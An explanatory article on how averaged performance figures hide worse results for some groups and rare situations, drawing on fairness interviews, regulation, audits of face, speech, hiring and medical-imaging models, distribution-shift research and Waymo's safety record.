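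None of these studies used a random sample. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and they think their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. The percentages below describe only the participants, and the differences between studies do not show a trend.

Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said that their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and that they often did it on their own initiative. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none. Boufaied and colleagues asked what happens when fairness competes with performance, usability or a deadline. Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. One participant put features first and called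 fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", while some of those who treated it as a core value said they would postpone a release for it.

The workshops showed how easily teams put this aside for other work. Madaio and colleagues left two to six weeks between the two sessions and encouraged the teams to keep planning in the meantime, but none of the seven had discussed the topics again. One product manager described constant pressure to release more, faster, in many languages at once, and resistance to anything that slowed releases.

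A known weakness can stay unfixed because the team has no number to improve. Holstein and colleagues asked roughly 70 survey respondents whether their team had fairness metrics, and only 23% said it did. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, three of the 26 participants used explicit fairness metrics, 11 used ordinary measures such as accuracy or F1 as a stand-in, and 12 reported little or no evaluation of fairness. A team that uses such a stand-in could conclude that its model is fair without having checked.

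Teams then tend to find problems after release. Of the respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only once a system was in use, despite user studies. An engineer working on image classification told Holstein and colleagues that a team finds out when "someone raises hell online". Several teams looked for security risks in advance but relied on complaints to find fairness problems. This favours groups that complain loudly or that journalists notice.

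Teams often have good reasons not to record who belongs to which group. Privacy rules restrict what companies collect, and US schools often bar developers of educational software from collecting pupils' race or sex. One hiring team built a tool to estimate applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

Some teams in the workshops considered asking their own colleagues for demographic data instead, but they recognised that a technology company's employees do not write or speak like all its customers. Other teams had no budget to collect more data or label what they had.

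A team cannot test every group, and workshop participants argued at length about where to start. Some wanted to begin with the worst harms but had no way to measure them. Others suggested starting with groups they already had data on, or with problems that were easy to fix. One text prediction team had quickly improved its results for British English, though British English speakers are probably not the people its system serves worst. Teams also considered which failures would look bad in a newspaper.

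Commercial priorities influenced these choices. Companies often ranked languages in tiers by business opportunity, and one manager worried that speakers of a third-tier language might get a useful feature two years after everyone else. One fraud detection team's customers were money-transfer companies, which chose the metric. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. The companies could still care about a lower false positive rate for one group of senders, but mainly if it affected their business.

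Even a team that knows about a weakness may not know how to fix it, and trying a fix can be slow. Holstein and colleagues heard about an image captioning system that recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures, but a developer explained that he could check pictures of Beyoncé and not of a star from Taiwan, because nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like. The team also had to guess how many pictures would be enough, and finding out could take two weeks.

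Changes can also have side effects. The same developer described updates that improved the fairness figures but annoyed some users, whose results got slightly worse. Several teams feared this, so they patched individual complaints and left the cause alone. But patches are sometimes the best option. One captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This solved the immediate problem without retraining the model, but made the captions less specific.

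### Documentation and legal duties

One response is to make developers record their results by group. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and lists its intended use, limits and test results, ideally for each relevant group. Cards can help buyers compare products, but developers cannot report results they have never measured. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, a data science manager described designing model cards for his company, but ten of the 26 participants reported no official documentation of fairness requirements.

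The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation a legal duty. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must state in the instructions for use, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. Their technical documentation must also cover accuracy by group. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for each group. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI medical devices report results for subgroups.

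Lending in the United States has a longer record of what legal pressure can do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit by race, sex, age and other characteristics. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending unit, and nearly all said they had to test models for discrimination.

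The law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that produces worse outcomes for a protected group without an adequate business reason, whatever the intention. Lenders check for disparate treatment by reviewing each input to a model and removing those that stand in for race or sex. They check for disparate impact by comparing the model's results between groups, usually only for the models that pose the highest risk. Lenders often lack data on race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in a white paper.

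If a lender finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few firms build thousands of candidates and, among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance, pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. This reverses the usual priorities, since performance only has to be good enough.

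A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Regulators regularly examine lenders whether or not anyone has complained. Participants worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Employment law relies much more on individual complaints. One lawyer also pointed out that a company with no duty to test can increase its legal risk by testing, since it then has a record of the problem.

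But examinations have not stopped lenders from favouring a single metric. The business side of a lender can reject the fair lending unit's advice and accept the legal risk. Many firms also tolerate almost no loss of performance. Some modellers insisted on a score of 0.50 on a standard measure of how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay, and would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another noted that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. A firm that accepts such a decline has a weak case for refusing a much smaller one to narrow a gap between groups.

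Some obstacles come from the law, or from cautious readings of it. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, to avoid any suspicion of disparate treatment. In some firms the builders may not even see the test results. An engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because with enough runs they could work out the demographic information the firm is withholding.

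Firms also focus on what examiners check. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. Regulators had not set a figure for how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model, and several participants wanted one.

The pressure from regulators has since weakened. After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently held that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and the change to the rule does not settle whether it does. Lenders may therefore still face lawsuits, but participants had described regulators' examinations as a stronger reason to test than lawsuits.

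## Which groups have been found to be served worse?

Much of the public evidence about gaps between groups comes from outside researchers who test products already in use.

### Faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual collections of face pictures contained mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a new one with a fairly even mix of women and men and of darker and lighter skin. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates.

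| | Overall, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Overall, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | | | | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos | | | | 6.6% | 22.5% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but about 70% of Microsoft's mistakes in 2017.

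The three companies in the first audit greatly reduced their errors on the group they had served worst, and their overall error rates fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had large gaps between groups. This suggests that the publicity made a difference, although nobody had measured those two products in 2017. The three companies also knew by then how the auditors had tested them, and good results on formal portraits are weak evidence of how well a product handles blurry or badly lit pictures.

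Nobody can repeat the comparison in full today, because IBM left the general face recognition business in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, face matching, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. It found that many gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, though a few of those that search large databases had no detectable gap. More recent tests of face-matching software for the UK police also found differences by race.

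### Speech

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched clips from the two groups by length and by the speakers' age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate was at least 50% on 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

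Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates for both Black and white speakers (27% and 15%), and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). A customer who chose the system with the lowest overall error rate would therefore also have chosen the best one available for Black speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues also compared how the systems transcribed identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar cannot fully explain the gap. The researchers attributed most of it to the part of the systems that handles sound, and recommended training on more speech by Black people. Region may account for some of the gap, since the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States.

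Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems still make far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. Employers, teachers and doctors now use transcripts from these systems, so the errors can affect hiring decisions, grades and patient records.

Better systems do not necessarily narrow the gap. Roll and Graham tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*. As models got larger and better at understanding native speakers, the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers grew. This can happen even when second-language speakers gain more. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 20% to 12% for second-language speakers. Second-language speakers see eight fewer errors per 100 words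 and native speakers six fewer, but the second-language error rate is now three times the native rate, up from twice.

Many newer systems answer spoken questions directly instead of only transcribing speech, so a speaker's accent could affect the answer even if the model understands every word. Audits have found that these effects are mostly small and depend on the task.

*VIBE* (2026) measures how much a model's answers shift with the speaker's accent. In recordings of 24 speakers, the average shift was largest when people asked for advice (8.25 on the study's scale) and smallest when the model reviewed job candidates (1.97). Most of the larger differences were statistically significant, and the models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings. A shift does not necessarily mean worse service, because two different pieces of advice can be equally good.

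*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to pick the worst answer in each of 238 sets, which covered six accents. It chose the answer to an Eastern European speaker 52 times and the answer to a Chinese speaker 45 times. If the accents appeared equally often, chance would give about 40 each. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The models tested were about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ended in a tie. One of the models, LFM2-Audio, showed a clearer gap in helpfulness. Its answers were most helpful to southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern European speakers.

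On multiple-choice questions, a speaker's accent can affect a model's accuracy less than the order of the answer options. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested a Voxtral model on questions spoken in American, British and Indian English. With the options in one order, its accuracy ranged from 78.75% to 80.5% across the speakers' accents and sexes. Reordering the options changed its accuracy by up to 5.25 points, and Indian women then tied with British men for the highest score.

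### Job applications

Pooled results can also hide gaps in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications that software from the company pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers are unlikely to consider the others.

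US guidelines compare the share of applicants selected from each group. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant, the gap is called adverse impact and can prompt an investigation.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published combined figures and also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

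However, the guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated the rates for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact against them. With so many tests, some positions will show adverse impact by chance, but 10.6% still did after a statistical correction for this. About a quarter of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against them.

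An invented example shows how the combined figures can look acceptable when the separate ones do not.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Second job | 20 of 50 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.90 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, but the combined figures pass because more of the Black applicants applied for the job for which most applicants are recommended. Simpson's paradox works the same way, although here the gap shrinks rather than reverses.

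Most positions did not show adverse impact, and the gaps varied by group and occupation. After the correction, 0.8% of positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants. For Black applicants, the share was 16.7% in computer and mathematical jobs and 3.1% in sales, but these figures are based on only 48 and 64 positions. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants.

The audit measured who got recommended and did not test whether the games predict success at work, so it cannot show whether the models were wrong about Black applicants more often than about white ones. It does show that a company can have a gap despite trying to prevent one. Outside researchers who had inspected seven pymetrics models found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation for the gap is distribution shift, since job applicants may differ from the employees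 and random players in the training data.

### Medical images

Most studies of bias in medical imaging use chest X-rays and compare patients by sex, race or sometimes age, as Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez note in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (2025). Researchers have studied other characteristics much less, so a lack of reported performance gaps for them is weak evidence that none exist.

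Some chest X-ray models missed disease at the highest rate in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, according to a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cited in *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical models. An audit that only compared women with men and Black patients with white patients could understate a problem that mainly affects Black women.

The right remedy also depends on the type of gap. Lotfinia and colleagues found that chest X-ray models using 13 different image encoders (networks that turn a picture into numbers for a classifier) had similar AUCs across racial groups but different false positive rates. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Retraining can have side effects. AuntMinnieEurope reported that German researchers reduced the differences between women and men in a pneumonia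 model, but that narrowing one gap widened another.

Other audits have found almost no difference by race. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a research model to distinguish normal mammogram patches from patches a radiologist had marked as suspicious. The data came from one US academic institution and included similar numbers of patches from Black and white patients. The table shows results on 13,390 test patches.

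| | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| White patients | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Black patients | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Patients of other races | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| Least dense breasts | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Densest breasts | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Architectural distortion | 82.6% | 81.0% |

In architectural distortion, the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a visible lump. The model missed 19% of these abnormalities, compared with 5% to 6% of masses, asymmetries and calcifications. As in Kale and Bajwa's audit, a breakdown by demographics alone would not have shown this difference.

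Hospitals that buy commercial software often cannot compare how well it works for different groups. Walston and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University reviewed the published evidence on radiology products in June 2026 and concluded that it contains too little information on patients' demographics and results by group to estimate bias.

### Why the gaps arise

One common cause is too few training examples. Collections of skin pictures contain far fewer images of young people and of people with darker skin, and models recognise skin diseases less reliably in both groups, according to heise online's *Hannover Messe* report of April 2026. The report also describes a German project that generates artificial pictures to fill the gap. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) reports that a more recent study also found considerable gaps in dermatology image databases. The face audits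 offer some evidence that better data helps. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data before its results for darker-skinned women improved, although it had also changed the classifier.

A group can have plenty of examples and still get worse results because its cases are harder. The mammography model trained on nearly as many patches from the densest breasts (2,969) as from the least dense (3,218), yet its accuracy was seven points lower on the densest. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so it can hide a tumour or resemble one. Most of the difference came from false alarms, and Woo and colleagues found that density still raised the risk of a false alarm after they adjusted for race and age.

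Labels can also be less accurate for some groups. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues asked 27 court reporters in Philadelphia to transcribe recordings of African American English, and about 40% of the transcribed sentences contained a mistake. A speech recogniser trained on such transcripts would learn some of the mistakes.

Wrong labels in the test data also distort measured accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time in each of two groups. The first group's labels are all correct, but 10% of the second group's are wrong at random. The model's measured accuracy is then 95% in the first group and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% in the second. Measured accuracy can also be too high if the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, because its wrong answers then match the wrong labels.

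### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Sometimes the labels accurately record the wrong quantity. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward those in the top 3%. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

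At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The developers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care.

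Breaking down the software's results by race would not by itself have revealed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of care a year in one group and $800 in another, and a model predicts every patient's cost with zero error. If the program takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000, patients in the first group qualify with four conditions, while patients in the second need five.

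Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they had separate data on patients' health, such as chronic conditions and blood pressure, to compare with the risk scores. Comparing how many people from each group got into the program might have raised suspicion, but a difference in numbers could also reflect a difference in need. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection, the Black share of those automatically put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

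Cost was a poor target for deciding who needed help, though it is easy to obtain from billing records and reasonable for a hospital that wants to forecast its spending. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

The mammography labels have a milder form of this problem. They record what a radiologist considered suspicious, which is often not cancer, so high recall mainly means the model agrees with radiologists. Checking whether it misses more cancers in one group than another would require confirmed diagnoses, but only 175 of the 13,390 test patches had a cancer diagnosis.

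## What does a good test score say about situations missing from the data?

Breaking down a score by group only helps with the groups and situations in the test data. A developer who trains and tests an X-ray model at one hospital and then sells it to another has no results for the second hospital's patients, scanners or working habits. The difference between the two hospitals' data is an example of distribution shift, which can lower the model's accuracy even if nobody changes the model.

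A model's score can fall a long way in situations missing from the data if the model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to appear with a certain disease. A model that relies on the marking can miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use it.

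Suppose model A judges X-rays by the lungs alone and gets 85% right at both hospitals. Model B also uses the marking, and gets 92% right at the first hospital but 76% at the second. The development set comes from the first hospital, so the team keeps B. More test images from that hospital would only make the team surer of its choice, because the marking helps B there. Comparing sick patients with and without the marking could expose the problem, as it did with chest drains, but someone would first have to suspect the marking.

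How much this should worry a team depends on how often the ranking of two models on familiar data reverses on new data.

### Better models usually stay better

The most reassuring evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, whose experiments involved more than 3,000 trained models. They tested each model on held-out data of the same kind as its training data, then on data from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of data sets the points fell almost exactly on a rising line. (The line is straight only on a scale with stretched ends, where going from 84% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%.)

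For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, accuracy on pictures from that collection accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, the figure was 98.4%. Those models learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013, and their new test used images from 2016 to 2018. The satellite result is especially encouraging for model selection because the new score was accuracy in whichever region of the world the model handled worst. The figure was lower for models that identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in new places, at 88% for models that had first trained on a general picture collection and 54% for models that had not.

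Older theory only limited how far apart a model's accuracies on the two data sets could be, which left room for almost any ranking on the new data unless the data sets were very similar. But Miller and colleagues found that enlarging a model, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line. Even old and simple methods fell on the same line as modern neural networks. As with ImageNet, models can lose many points on new data and still keep their order.

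One exception was a set of models for detecting tumours in pictures of tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strongly altering the training pictures, a common way to make models less sensitive to such differences, reduced the spread but did not remove it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even be enough to make the models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

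### Searching for a reversal

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether averaging could produce the line. In an invented example of how this might happen, three models learn to recognise animals from one set of cameras, and a new camera supplies 70 daylight pictures and 30 night pictures.

| | Familiar pictures | New daylight pictures | New night pictures | All new pictures |
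|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| Second model | 85% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Third model | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

The models rank in the same order on the new pictures as a whole, but the order reverses on pictures taken at night. Perhaps the better models do well by day because they rely more on colour, which causes errors in the dark.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such subsets without knowing in advance what they would contain. For each task, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, varying their design, starting point and training settings, and measured each model's accuracy on familiar data. They then ran every model on the new data and recorded which examples it got right. With these records, they could calculate every model's accuracy on any subset of the new examples and correlate it with accuracy on familiar data. A correlation of 1 means the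 two accuracies rise together along a straight line, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, with a penalty if their total strays from the chosen size. The researchers use 60% of the models for the search and another 20% to choose the best settings. They calculate the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

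They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset with a reversal for each task.

| Task | Source of the new data | New examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a chest X-ray show any abnormality? | Another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Is an online comment toxic? | Comments mentioning different groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
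| Does a tissue sample contain a tumour? | One new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Which object is in the photo? | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Does a tissue sample contain a tumour? | A second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Which animal is in the picture? | A camera in a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Which object is in the picture? | Sketches instead of photos and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

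(Salaudeen and colleagues round these shares and give the range as 6% to 75%.)

The chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections and tested on new images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. An appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, so the exact figure is uncertain, though both are clearly negative. The next table uses the appendix's figures to show how the correlation depends on the number of images selected.

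| X-rays selected | Share | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so a smaller sample alone does not produce a reversal. The last column shows a test of whether OODSelect merely picks out difficult images. For sets of up to 1,000 difficult X-rays, the correlation was exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, so accuracy did not vary between models. Larger sets showed some reversal, with correlations as low as −0.44, but much less than the search found.

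Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some families of neural network and checked the result on others. The reversal was weaker on those other families but still appeared. The models therefore seem to share the weakness, as one would expect if they had learned the same misleading patterns from the same training data.

### How much does the reversal prove?

The method searches for subsets that reverse the models' ranking, so finding even a large one is not necessarily a sign of a problem. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 new images. Both are right on 800 and both are wrong on 50. The better model alone is right on 100, and the worse model alone on 50. If we remove 51 of the 100 images that only the better model gets right, the worse model wins by 850 to 849 on the remaining 949. The better model then loses on about 95% of the data, although nothing is wrong with it. Reversing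 the order of hundreds of models with a single subset is much harder, and it is harder still for models that the search never used, which is why the check on held-out models matters. But there was no similar check with held-out images, so it is unclear how well the pattern would carry over to the hospital's next patients.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT EECS that the best average model could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is too strong for the upper end of the range, because the largest subsets are those where the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset is only just negative enough to count. At a correlation of −0.3, a model two standard deviations above average on familiar data would typically be 0.6 standard deviations below average on the subset. If accuracies follow a bell curve, it would still beat about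 a quarter of the models. Her description fits smaller subsets better. On 40,000 of the X-rays, more than half of the total, the correlation was −0.97, and the ranking of models was almost exactly reversed.

Even a near-perfect reversal can involve a small loss, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose a better model loses one percentage point on 77% of the images and gains ten points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. A hospital might gladly accept that, but it would be less willing if the lost point consisted mainly of missed cancers.

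Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, but the X-ray collections also follow different labelling rules, which could cause reversals too. If two hospitals label borderline cases differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's rules very well will be marked wrong on more of those cases at the second. The comparison with difficult images does not rule out this explanation.

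The selected X-rays also don't form a group that a doctor would easily recognise. They differ from the full collection in sex, race and some findings, but the reported differences are modest. For example, a label for miscellaneous conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full collection. The wildlife pictures are easier to interpret. The selected ones include bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out look more like the training pictures, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

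The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from many pictures paired with text and can do these tasks without training on the tasks' own examples. The weakest correlation between their accuracy on the "familiar" images and their accuracy on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 across the five image tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove such models are robust. The models may have seen these public collections during training, so either both sets of images were familiar to them or neither was. The result does suggest that the selected images are a problem mainly for models trained on one particular dataset, and a team that starts from a general model may face different weak spots.

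Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the conference proceedings, where they write that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. In another version of the abstract, they write that it "is often an artifact". Their work gives a team no reason to prefer a model that scores lower on familiar data, since that model would probably also do worse on the new data overall. But a hospital that tests a model on its own patients and gets a good average still needs to check the results for separate groups of patients.

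### Driverless cars and rare situations

Tests of driverless cars often lack certain scenarios, and even a very large test can contain few examples of a rare one. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower than for human drivers.

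The results Waymo publishes for individual cities and crash types are also good. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The rate of all crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

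The same cars have repeatedly failed in two situations that human drivers know well. One is a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing, which other drivers must stop for because children may be crossing. After a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus in September 2025, the school district in Austin reviewed its own video and found more cases. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes 19 of them, including five after Waymo had assured the district in writing about its software updates.

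The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its latest fixes were enough. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the violations continued and had reached 24 by January. Waymo had even tested its software on the district's buses in December. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a case from 12 January 2026 along with the earlier ones.

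The other situation is a closed or obstructed freeway. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. Two of the reasons, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), were that three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the cars had entered the construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*,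 2026). After the order, Waymo stopped using freeways in every city, and further recalls followed later in November (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

None of this contradicts the 82%, because illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash and so does not count. The freeway incidents would not count either. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them.

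Even actual crashes in a rare situation would hardly affect the average. A situation that takes up one mile in every 10,000 would account for about 27,000 of Waymo's miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars were fifty times as dangerous as people in this situation, they would have about five, which would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes by about half a percentage point. Showing that failures in such a situation are rare takes a great many encounters with it, however many ordinary miles the cars have driven.

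Waymo replies that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet challenges such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light. It argues that if the cars could not handle many of these situations, their crash rate would not be so much lower than that of human drivers. This is a good argument about dangers common enough to cause a large share of crashes. It does not work for school buses or construction zones, where failures usually injure nobody and so barely change the average.

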